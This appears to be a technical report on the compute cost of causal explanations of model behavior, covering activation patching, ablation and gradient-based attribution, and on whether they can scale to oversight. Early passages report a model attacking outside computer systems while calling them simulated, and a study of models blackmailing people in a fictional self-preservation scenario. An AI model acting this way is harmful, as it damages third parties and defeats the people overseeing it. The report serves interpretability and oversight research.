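# The compute cost of causal explanations of AI behavior, and whether they can scale to oversight

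## Causal explanations and how to measure their cost

A causal explanation of an AI model's behavior is an account of which parts of the model, or of its written reasoning, produced a particular output. It differs from other explanations in how people test it. They change the part in question, run the model again and see whether the output changes. The extra runs use computing power, in some methods thousands of times as much as producing the original output. This matters for oversight, which means checking what a model does closely enough to catch and correct bad behavior. Oversight can check every response if each check uses a fraction of the computing power needed to generate the response, but not if it uses a thousand times as much.

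Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced a question of this kind in 2026. During a security exercise, one of its models had taken harmful actions against outside computer systems while stating in its written reasoning that those systems were simulated. The transcript alone could not show whether the stated belief caused the actions, because it recorded only one version of events. The researchers went back to two points in the transcript, edited the preceding text to make the systems look more real or more simulated, and let the model continue from there. When they added signs of realism at the second point, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45%. It dropped its original route only when the text stated outright that the target was live on the public internet.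 The stated belief seems to have had little effect on the actions, though the model may have behaved differently because edited text and simulated responses cannot perfectly reproduce the original situation.

Each edit was an intervention, which is a change made to a model's input, internal activity or reasoning text to measure the effect on the output.

### Inside one run of a model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts the list using the model's parameters, which are values set during training. The intermediate numbers are called activations. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from the input to a prediction of the next token. The model writes a response by predicting one token after another.

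A backward pass starts from a score of the output, such as how much more likely the model is to answer "yes" than "no", and works back through the layers to compute gradients. The gradient for an activation is the rate at which the score would change if that one number changed very slightly.

Interventions on activations have a simple notation, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, use throughout. In slightly simplified form:

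effect of S = M(x) − M(x, with S set to h)

Here x is the input, S is the part of the model being tested, h is the replacement value and M is the score of the output. The first term comes from the original run, if a record of it exists. The second requires running the model again, because the original run did not compute what the model would have done with S changed. Answering one question about one part therefore takes at least one more run. If the model picks its words partly at random, one more run is not enough, because two runs can differ even without an intervention.

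### Why a correlation is not enough

Probes, small classifiers that read activations, can find an activation that accompanies the behavior with far less compute than a rerun. But Barez and colleagues point out that a model's activations can hold information that no later layer uses. A probe will read this information just as accurately as information the model does use.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that a truth-detecting probe was a poor but still somewhat useful guide to what caused a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and broke its activations down into 16,384 features, patterns that may each stand for a recognizable concept. They then ranked the features twice, by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only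 about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe favored and 1% for random ones. The difference was smaller in a stricter test, where they ranked features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other. There, removing shared features flipped 12% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features.

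Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a wider gap in Pythia, a family of open models with public snapshots from different stages of training. At all six model sizes, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest snapshot. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than a random push. Xun used the simplest push, at a single site, so a more elaborate intervention might still have worked.

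Interventions can mislead too. If removing some information leaves the output unchanged, the model may have a second copy of that information or reach the same answer another way. Barez and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that the model does not use the information. Ruling out a cause can take many more runs than finding one.

### Counting operations

A forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives that the backward pass takes about 2N operations per token to compute gradients for the activations and another 2N to compute gradients for the parameters. Training needs both, for a total of about 4N. A researcher who only wants to know how the output responds to the activations can skip the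 parameter gradients.

The table applies these rules to a model with 8 billion parameters and a request of 2,000 tokens, prompt and response together (calculated here).

| Step | Operations per token | 8-billion-parameter model, per token | Same model, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2N | 16 billion | 32 trillion |
| Gradients for activations only | 2N more | 16 billion | 32 trillion |
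| Full training backward pass | 4N | 32 billion | 64 trillion |

Many published estimates use the larger figure for the backward pass. Epoch AI estimates that a backward pass in training typically takes twice the compute of a forward pass, with exceptions between one and three times. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the same factor for a method that needs two forward passes and one backward pass, so the total is about four forward passes. The method needs only activation gradients, so skipping the parameter gradients reduces the total to about three (calculated here).

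The rule needs two corrections in practice. For models known as mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, N should count only the parameters in use. The rule also ignores the work of comparing each token with the others in the text, which grows with the square of the text's length. How To Scale Your Model puts the ratio of this extra work to the rest at T/8D, where T is the number of tokens and D is the width of the model (the length of each token's list of numbers). With a width of 4,096, a plausible value for an 8-billion-parameter model, the extra work adds about 6% at 2,000 tokens. It roughly quadruples the total for a transcript of 100,000 tokens, which an AI agent can produce in a long task (both figures calculated here).

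### The cost ratio

The cost ratio, R, is the compute spent on an explanation divided by the compute of the behavior it explains. For the 2,000-token request above, rerunning the text once with one activation changed gives R = 1. A thousand such reruns take 32 quadrillion operations, so R = 1,000.

The size of the model cancels out of this ratio as long as the reruns use the same model and the same length of text. But larger models have more parts to test, and the number of reruns tends to grow with them, so a ratio from a small model may not hold for a large one. Changing an activation late in a text doesn't affect the computation for any earlier token, so an operator who has stored those results can shorten the rerun by starting from the point of the change. If the change is halfway through the text, this saves about half a run (calculated here, ignoring the length correction).

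Researchers elsewhere in machine learning already measure compute in a similar unit. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) uses the "forward-equivalent pass", which is based on measured time. A simple gradient method took about 2.5 passes, and occlusion, which hides parts of the input and reruns the model, took about 46. The gradient method needs one forward and one backward pass. By the rules above, that should take 2 forward-equivalent passes if the software skips parameter gradients and 3 if it computes them, and the measured figure is between the two.

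A compute ratio that is tolerable for a few transcripts becomes unworkable for very many. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Causally explaining every one at R = 100 would have taken as much compute as producing about 48 billion transcripts (calculated here).

### Setup costs and when they pay off

Some methods bring R down by doing expensive work in advance, for instance by training a second model to predict the results of interventions. That one-time expense is the setup cost. If a method has setup cost F, produces n explanations and spends c on each, then

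average cost per explanation = F/n + c

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) accounts for its own training this way: the training cost per explanation vanishes as the number of explanations grows. Spreading a setup cost over many explanations is called amortization. Against a direct method that needs no setup and costs d per explanation, with d greater than c, the investment pays off once

n > F/(d − c)

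Suppose the setup consists of training on a billion tokens with the 8-billion-parameter model, at 6N operations per token for a forward and a full backward pass. That takes 48 quintillion operations, the same as 1.5 million of the 2,000-token requests. Suppose also that each later explanation has R = 1. If the direct method has R = 1,000, the setup saves as much compute as it used after about 1,500 explanations. If the direct method is a gradient estimate with R = 3, this takes 750,000 explanations (all calculated here). A learned shortcut can save a lot of compute compared with brute force but little compared with a fast approximation, so any claim about savings depends heavily on the comparison chosen.

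Published figures show the same pattern at a smaller scale. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports about 5 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) to record activations from 24 million tokens, then about 8 hours to analyze 1,000 features. Recording takes 38% of the total time. For 10,000 features it would take about 6%, if analysis time grows in proportion (calculated here). These figures exclude the training of the transcoders, interpretable stand-ins for a model's layers, which were already available. A developer with a new model might have to train new ones. Updates to a model also limit n, because an explanation tool built for last month's parameters may not fit this month's.

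### What operation counts leave out

Two explanations with the same R can differ widely in delay. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that one ordinary decision by a robot-control model takes 0.079 seconds, while a causal explanation with 100 interventions takes 5.18 seconds. The explanation takes about 66 times as long (calculated here), rather than 100 times, because the hardware can process many interventions in parallel. That is still too slow for real-time control, but suitable for safety checks afterwards. Parallel hardware helps less when each step has to wait for the one before. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and adding processors would do little to shorten a full replay of one.

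Memory can run out before compute does. A backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and How To Scale Your Model counts about 20 stored values per token, per layer and per unit of width, at two bytes each. Assuming 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the 2,000-token request needs about 10 gigabytes for activations, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model's parameters at the same precision (calculated here). Engineers can store fewer activations and recompute the rest, which uses less memory but more operations.

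Running the analysis on other machines also adds network traffic. Sending just one list of activations per token and layer for that request would move about half a gigabyte (calculated here), while the text itself takes a few kilobytes.

Someone then has to interpret the result. Barez and colleagues list researcher time and slower experiments among the main burdens of studying a model's internals. AI systems can do part of the interpretation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that makes 13 model calls and uses about 17,000 tokens to describe one feature, 34 times the cost of a single-call baseline. Each description cost only $0.006, but AI interpretations can be wrong, so they need checking too. Anthropic used AI graders to classify its edited reruns and could not check all of their classifications by hand.

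### Fidelity, and two meanings of "resampling"

An explanation that takes little compute is useful only if it is close to right. Fidelity is how closely an explanation agrees with the effects that researchers measure when they carry out the interventions. Barez and colleagues, who call this attribution faithfulness, list three measures of it: the correlation between predicted and measured effects, the average size of the error, and the share of a difference in behavior between two inputs that researchers can reproduce by copying the identified components' activations from one run into the other. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, if three components have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 and a method assigns them 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect but the average error is 18. Researchers could use such a method to choose which component to test next, but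 not to judge whether any of them mattered much. Measuring fidelity also requires real interventions, so a developer who relies on a method that takes less compute still has to run the interventions on a sample of cases.

In this literature, "resampling" refers to two different interventions. In resampling ablation, a researcher replaces an activation with the corresponding activation from another, randomly chosen input. The text stays fixed, so one forward pass can process all of its tokens in parallel. In rollout resampling, the researcher cuts off the model's written reasoning at some point and has the model write new continuations, called rollouts. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used rollouts to test whether statements about self-preservation drove models to blackmail in a fictional scenario, and found almost no effect. Both interventions take about 2N FLOPs per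 token, but a rollout has to produce its tokens one after another, and *Thought Branches* used 100 rollouts per sentence.

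## Patching and ablating one component at a time

Activation patching is the standard way to measure what one part of a model contributes to an output. A researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and sees how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with a question of fact:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
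2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. This is the altered run.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record how strongly it prefers "Rome" to "Paris". This is the clean run.
4. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved from the altered run.
5. Measure how far the preference for "Rome" has dropped.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other component of interest.

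In the notation used earlier, with x′ for the altered prompt and S(x′) for the component's activation on it:

effect of S = M(x) − M(x, with S set to S(x′))

M is often a difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logits more than probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Computing a score takes almost no compute next to a forward pass, so researchers can score each patched run in several ways.

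Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, patched a sound classifier one module at a time. They copied activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner into a run on a recording of rain. Patching the first module raised the vacuum-cleaner logit from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the model's answer. Patching the second or third module alone also changed the answer, but patching a later module did not. Each module took a separate forward pass.

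Patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that detect a question about political leaders. Finding those takes another pair of prompts and another full round of patching.

### What to put in place of an activation

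Ablation removes a component's contribution, and researchers do this in three main ways. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero and needs no other run. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, which takes one initial pass over the dataset. The result of resampling ablation, introduced above, depends on which other input the researcher draws, so a stable estimate can take several reruns per component.

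Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling. Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work equally well without it. Later layers may rely on the component's activations staying in their usual range, and a zero can fall far outside that range. Resampling instead uses an activation that the model produces on a different input, so the value is realistic but unconnected to the current input.

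The choice of replacement activations can change which method scores higher. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested how well several methods recover circuits that other researchers had already worked out by hand. They scored each method from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In one task, two named people go to a store, one hands something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Their own method, ACDC, scored 0.87 on this task when it replaced activations with those from altered prompts, but only 0.54 when it replaced them with zeros. A gradient-based ranking scored 0.79 either way, so it beat ACDC only when zeros were used. On two tiny models built from known programs, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros but scored 0.68 and 0.20 with altered-prompt activations.

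Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that published scores are hard to compare because each research group's software fixes its own kind of ablation. Results can also depend on the amount of noise when the altered run is produced by adding random noise to the input. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noise only slightly weaker than in the original experiments can leave the model able to give the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input make models behave abnormally. To check whether an explanation holds under a different kind of ablation, a developer has to run the whole set of interventions again.

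### Counting the passes

Each pair of prompts needs a clean run, an altered run and one patched run per component. With n pairs and k components, that makes

passes = n(k + 2), or about nk

Explaining one response using one altered prompt therefore has a cost ratio R of about k. Averaging over n altered prompts raises R to about nk (both calculated here).

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one MLP block, which processes each token separately. The model therefore has 156 components. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 connections among them and the model's input and output. Most of these, 28,512, link an attention head to one of the three inputs of a head in a later layer (calculated here). The table shows the number of patched runs for a 16-token prompt and for the 50 prompts in Conmy and colleagues'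 name experiment (all calculated here, except the number of connections).

| What the researcher patches in GPT-2 small | Patched runs, one prompt | Patched runs, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Each head and MLP block, at all tokens together | 156 | 7,800 |
| Each head and MLP block, at each token separately | 2,496 | 124,800 |
| Each connection, at all tokens together | 32,923 | about 1.6 million |

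Splitting components by token makes their number depend on the length of the text. At 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 can read, the 156 components become about 160,000 (calculated here). Conmy and colleagues did not split components by token in a test on computer code because the long prompts would have slowed them down too much. As a result, they could not detect what earlier researchers had found by hand, that one attention head did two jobs at different places in the text.

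Larger models don't always have many more connections at this level. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts just over 79,000 in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. But the model used different circuits for different versions of one simple task, adding two numbers. Sun divided the task into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, and the circuits fell into about five groups. The model tended to use a different circuit when the longer number came first than when it came second, and in some cases swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20%. A developer therefore can't assume that an explanation of one prompt carries over to a similar one. Patching every connection for a single prompt from each subtask would take about 5 million runs (calculated here).

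The count grows much faster when researchers look inside the blocks. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues estimated in *AtP* (2024) that a full sweep over small components could take millions or billions of forward passes in the largest models. Their example was Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it has 2.7 billion neurons to test, counting each one separately at each token. Testing them all to explain one prediction would take as much compute as running the model on about 2.8 trillion tokens (calculated here).

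Learned features, the patterns that researchers extract from activations, can be even more numerous. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples has 10 million features. Testing each one at every one of 2,000 tokens would take 20 billion runs. But most features are inactive at any given token, and researchers can skip those because setting them to zero changes nothing. If 50 features are active per token in each of 32 layers, explaining a single response would take 3.2 million runs. That is about 100 quintillion operations, roughly twice as many as the billion-token training run in the earlier example (all calculated here).

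### Following connections and testing whole explanations

Patching a component changes everything downstream of it, so it can't show which later components pass the effect on. Path patching isolates the connection between two components. In the version described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which worked out the name circuit in GPT-2 small, researchers record a clean run and an altered run. They then rerun the clean prompt with the sending head set to its altered value and all other heads frozen at their clean values, and save what the receiving head would have computed. A final run inserts only that saved value. Each connection takes two more passes after the recordings, so testing every head-to-head connection in GPT-2 small would take about 57,000 passes per prompt (calculated here).

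Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* to test a claim about many paths at once. They give each path from input to output its own copy of the input, feed the altered text only to the paths that the claim treats as unimportant, and check how much the result changes. This avoids a separate run for each path, but a claim rarely passes its first test. They studied two heads that help a small two-layer model continue repeated text. They tested three claims, one for each of the heads' three inputs, about which paths feed that input. Separately, the claims explained 64%, 49% and 53% of the heads' effect, but together they explained only 28%. Adding more paths raised the combined figure to just 49%. With 100,000 text excerpts, these eight tests took at least 800,000 patched runs (calculated here).

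ACDC automates the search for a circuit. It starts with all connections in place and works back from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from the altered prompt, reruns the model and measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the full model. If the additional change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. Otherwise, it puts the connection back.

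Seth and colleagues note that this takes one forward pass per candidate connection. The older form of path patching takes two, but here one is enough because the software can swap one component's contribution directly in the input of another. In the name experiment, a run on a simplified graph with about 11,600 connections (this report's calculation) took 8 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the connections in a larger graph sometimes took several hours. ACDC decides on one connection at a time, and each decision affects the next, so extra processors can handle more prompts in parallel but can't test all the connections at once.

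In the 8-minute run, ACDC found nine heads, all of them in the 26-head circuit that researchers had found by hand. The 17 it missed included heads that work against the right answer. A much lower threshold recovered some of the missing heads, but it also added heads that nobody had documented as part of the circuit. In this case, ACDC's results can suggest where to look, but a component it drops may still belong to the circuit.

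Causal scrubbing tests a detailed explanation of what the components compute. Suppose a researcher thinks one component checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. If so, its activation on a list starting with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on a list starting with 8. Causal scrubbing makes every swap of this kind that the explanation allows in the same run, and replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with random ones. If the explanation is correct, the model's performance should stay roughly the same.

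The compute needed depends on how many steps the explanation has. For each step, the test draws new inputs for the steps it depends on, then does the same for each of those. Conmy and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially, and that each path needs part of a forward pass. If each step depends on three earlier ones, an explanation with four levels has 81 paths and one with ten levels has 59,049 (calculated here). A researcher has to repeat the test over many random draws, and start again if the explanation fails. This seems practical only for small models or simple explanations.

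### Saving compute without approximating

Running many patched copies of a prompt in one batch gives results sooner but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so R stays the same.

Reusing stored results reduces the compute needed, provided the researcher has enough memory to keep the clean run's intermediate results. The saving on earlier tokens described above applies to layers too, because a patch in one layer leaves all earlier layers unchanged. If the patches are spread evenly over layers and tokens, each rerun needs about a quarter of a full pass on average (calculated here, ignoring the length correction). This would reduce the 3.2 million feature tests to the equivalent of 800,000 full passes, which is still far too many for routine use.

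Searching in stages can save much more. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching large pieces of the model first and looking inside only those that matter. If a million components are split into 1,000 equal groups, patching each group once and then every member of the five most important groups takes 6,000 passes instead of a million (calculated here). Kramár and colleagues tried both a single level of grouping and groups within groups. They also patched random subsets of components on different prompts, then compared the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. This suits large sets of prompts, because each run provides evidence about every component.

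These searches measure effects exactly, but their conclusions about individual components are inexact. Kramár and colleagues' versions assume that a group's effect is close to the sum of its members' effects. If one component in a group pushes toward the answer and another pushes equally hard against it, the group will show no effect and the search will miss both. Each measurement also still requires a new run of the model, so *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) estimates the effects from gradients instead.

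### Backup components

Some components do little until another one is ablated. In the name circuit, when researchers ablate a head that copies the right name to the output, a backup head starts doing the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which this compensation made up about 70% of the lost contribution. The ablated head then appears to have only about 30% of its real effect, so a search with a strict threshold may drop it.

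A staged search can run into this problem even after it has found the right group. If that group contains both the main head and its backup, patching the whole group shows a large effect, but patching its members one at a time may show only small ones. ACDC has a related weakness. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output, and ACDC kept only one.

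Testing components in pairs would reveal many backups, but GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of heads and MLP blocks, and about 542 million pairs of connections (calculated here). Patching in the opposite direction takes far less compute. A researcher runs the altered prompt and restores one clean activation at a time to see whether that component is enough to bring back the original answer. If either of two components is enough, this method finds both, while corrupting them one at a time misses them. If the answer needs both components, only corrupting finds them. Patching in both directions only doubles the number of passes.

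Corrupting and restoring components one at a time can still miss one that matters. Suppose the model needs D and either A or B to produce the answer. Corrupting A alone has no effect because B is still intact, and restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect because D is still corrupted. Only a test that changes several components at once would show that A matters, and the number of combinations grows too fast to test them all in a large model.

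### Answers longer than one token

Most of these experiments score the prediction of a single next token. Kramár and colleagues limit their recommendations to such cases. An overseer is more likely to ask why a model gave certain advice or took a certain action, which can involve hundreds of tokens.

One option is to keep the original answer fixed and measure how a patch changes the probability of each of its words. This takes a single forward pass for the whole answer, so the counts above still hold. But it only shows whether the model became less likely to write those exact words. The patched model might still give the same advice in different words, or start the same way and then refuse.

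A researcher has to generate a new answer from the patched model to find out what it would have done. Suppose the prompt is 1,500 tokens long, each answer is 500 tokens, and the researcher generates 100 answers per patch to average out random word choices, processing the patched prompt only once. Each patch then takes about 26 times as much compute as the original response. For a model with GPT-2 small's 156 components, R is about 4,000, and for its 32,923 connections, R is about 850,000. Even with 100 answers each from the patched and unpatched models, a change of less than about 14 percentage points in how often the model behaves a certain way could be due to chance (all calculated here).

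Long answers also complicate the intervention. Once the patched model writes new words, the altered run has no matching activations to copy for them. The researcher can patch only the prompt, which leaves the component working normally while the model writes, or use zero or mean ablation for the new words, which can introduce distortions. Another model or a person then has to judge whether each new answer shows the behavior being studied, whereas a next-token experiment only requires comparing two logits.

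## Estimating many interventions at once with gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches on a prompt without carrying out any of them. It takes about three passes through the model, whether the model has 156 components or 2.7 billion. But it assumes that the score changes linearly with each activation, which is nearly true for some components and badly wrong for others.

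Let g be the gradient of the score M with respect to component S in the clean run. For a small change in S,

M(x, with S set to S(x′)) ≈ M(x) + (S(x′) − S(x)) · g

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which uses the slope of the score at the starting point and ignores any curve. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. The effect of a patch is M(x) minus the patched score, so

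estimated effect of S = (S(x) − S(x′)) · g

A forward pass on the clean prompt gives S(x) for every component, and one on the altered prompt gives every S(x′). One backward pass from the score gives every g, because it works back through all the layers anyway. Each estimate then takes only a few multiplications. R is therefore about 3, as calculated earlier, or about 2 if the developer kept the activations from the original run (calculated here).

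Nanda estimated that this saves a factor of 30,000 for testing every attention head at each of 100 tokens in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. The same arithmetic gives a factor of about 7.7 million for testing every neuron at each token (calculated here). Three passes can also cover a whole answer if M is the probability of its exact wording, but this has the same drawback as in exact patching.

### A good estimate and a bad one

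Suppose an attention head chooses between two earlier tokens, and an activation a sets the weight it gives to the one containing the answer:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

Suppose also that the score is 10 times this weight. If a is 0.5 on the clean prompt and 0.3 on the altered one, the weight falls from 0.622 to 0.574, so the true effect on the score is 0.48. The score's slope at a = 0.5 is 2.35, and multiplying it by the change of 0.2 in a gives an estimate of 0.47, which is 2% too low.

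Now suppose a is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, which lowers the score by 4.98. But at 6 the weight is so near its maximum that small changes in a hardly move it. Researchers call this saturation. The slope there is only 0.025, so the estimate is 0.15, about 1/34 of the true effect. Patching in the opposite direction makes the estimate too large. The slope at 0 is 2.5, so the estimated effect is 15, although the score can never exceed 10 (all figures calculated here).

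### Variants and their costs

Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to connections. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Estimating the effects of all 32,923 connections in GPT-2 small still takes three passes per prompt, so a 50-prompt experiment takes about 150 passes instead of 1.6 million (calculated here).

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues identified two common ways for attribution patching to miss important components, and designed AtP\* to fix both. One is saturated attention. When a query or key changes, AtP\* computes the head's new attention weights exactly and uses gradients only to estimate the effects that follow. Doing this for all heads together takes less than two extra forward passes.

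The other is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers, and the two effects can nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by just 4%, the estimated total is 0.008, which is 25 times too small (calculated here). AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect stops the two effects from cancelling, so the component gets a larger estimate. In the three worst misses that this fixed, the direct effect was 5 times the total, 12 times the total and zero, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects doesn't explain the third.

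Integrated gradients deal with curvature by averaging the gradient over m points between the altered input and the clean one. Each point needs a forward and a backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses five points, the number the method's developers recommend. Seth and colleagues describe a version, EAP-GP, that follows a curved path chosen to avoid saturated regions and takes roughly twice the compute.

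Relevance patching still takes three passes but changes the rules of the backward pass. For some functions, it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, which doesn't vanish when the function flattens out. Li and Subramani's version also treats attention weights as constants, so a component that matters only because it changes where a head attends scores zero.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for curvature. With δ for the change in the activation, S(x′) − S(x), and H for the Hessian, the table of the score's second derivatives,

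corrected effect of S = −δ · g − ½ δ · Hδ

Software can compute the Hessian-vector product Hδ without writing out all of H. If a single correction is too inaccurate, researchers can split the change into K smaller steps and correct each one. The bound on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

However, each component needs its own product. Zhang and Wang count one forward and two backward passes per head for a one-step correction, while an exact patch of the same head takes one forward pass. By this count, correcting an estimate takes more compute than measuring the effect directly. The table compares the methods on a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, the size of Llama-3.1-8B, and on the saturated example above (all figures calculated for this report).

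| Method | Passes for one pair of prompts | Estimate in the saturated example (true effect 4.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3 | 0.15 |
| Relevance patching | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 12 | 3.49 |
| AtP\* | 22 to 37 | 4.98 |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | about 3,100 | 0.59 |
| Second-order correction, 5 steps | about 15,400 | 4.88 |
| Exact patching of every head | 1,026 | 4.98 |

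Where AtP\* falls within its range depends on whether the software reuses intermediate results. Its estimate is exact in this example only because there is no curvature after the attention weight. The integrated-gradients figure assumes that all heads share the same points along the path. Using a separate path for each head takes more compute, and Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task for an 8-billion-parameter model.

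Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score that flags suspect estimates, so that only those need correcting. They report that on GPT-2 small, correcting the flagged heads gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the compute. But computing the score takes the same Hessian-vector product as a one-step correction, so the 28% seems to leave out the compute used for flagging.

### How close the estimates come

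In tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching identified the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, except their own repaired version of it. Those tests did not settle how large the method's errors are, which Zhang and Wang measured on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five heads with the largest exact effects, they expressed the average error as a percentage of the full range of exact effects.

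| Task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the right name (5 models) | 15–22% | 3–18% |
| Completing a date range with a later year (4 models) | 7–44% | 7–23% (3 models) |
| Completing a fact (5 models) | 42–69% | 32–64% |

Larger models did not have consistently larger errors. On factual completion, the error was 69% for Pythia-410M, 42% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 61% for Gemma-2-9B. How the prompt was altered may matter more than model size. Zhang and Wang swapped the names for the name task, but for the other two tasks they replaced a token with a random one, which can disturb the activations more. A single correction step raised Pythia-410M's error on the name task from 22% to 47%, though five steps brought it down to 18%.

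Gradient estimates can be more reliable for ranking attention heads than for measuring the size of each head's effect. On factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, the average error was 52%, but the rank correlation with exact patching across all heads was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was as low as 0.35 on Pythia-410M.

Zhang and Wang's most useful finding may be that most of the curvature behind these errors arises in the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. When they corrected estimates using only the component's own curvature, the error rose above 750%. This suggests that repairs near the component, such as the attention repair in AtP\*, leave much of the problem in place. Zhang and Wang did not test AtP\* directly, because it works with smaller units than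 whole heads.

Results also vary between architectures. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and exact effects in two robot-control models. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7. For π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changes to direction words would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but exact patching showed a negative effect. The estimates for other changes were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. Nanda had warned that the approximation works for small activations, such as the output of one head, but works badly for large ones, such as the combined state of a layer.

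### Checking the top candidates exactly

The estimates are better for ranking components than for measuring their effects. Researchers therefore usually screen every component with attribution patching, sort the results by size, and run exact patching on the top candidates.

With 100 exact checks, this takes three passes for the screening and 100 for the checks, so R is about 103. Reusing stored results, as described for exact patching above, would reduce R to about 28. Averaging over ten altered prompts would instead raise it from 103 to about 1,030. If the question is what the model would have written, and each check needs 100 newly generated answers, R is about 2,600. These figures were calculated here, with the same prompt and answer lengths as before. The number of components hardly affects R. Even for the neurons of Chinchilla 70B, screening and 100 checks take 103 passes.

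Whether 100 checks are enough depends on the question. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested neurons in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer. They counted how many exact checks each layer needed to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect, checking the largest estimates first. They also tested their own method, which uses 256 checks per layer.

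| Task | Checks per layer to reach 1% error | Share of the layer's neurons (calculated here) | Error with 256 checks and a shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a singular or plural verb | 32 | 0.2% | 0.71% |
| Supplying the right name | 2,416 | 17% | 0.94% |
| Completing a fact | 5,664 | 40% | 1.20% |

Their method relies on most of the errors on any one prompt having the same sign. The researchers patch a small sample of neurons with large, medium and small estimates, find the median error, and add it to every estimate they have not checked. They use the rest of the budget to check the neurons with the largest estimates. This reached the 1% target 7.9 times as fast as checking alone on the name task, but checking alone was faster on the verb task. The sample has to be representative, because the error usually went up when they calculated the correction from the neurons with the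 largest estimates instead.

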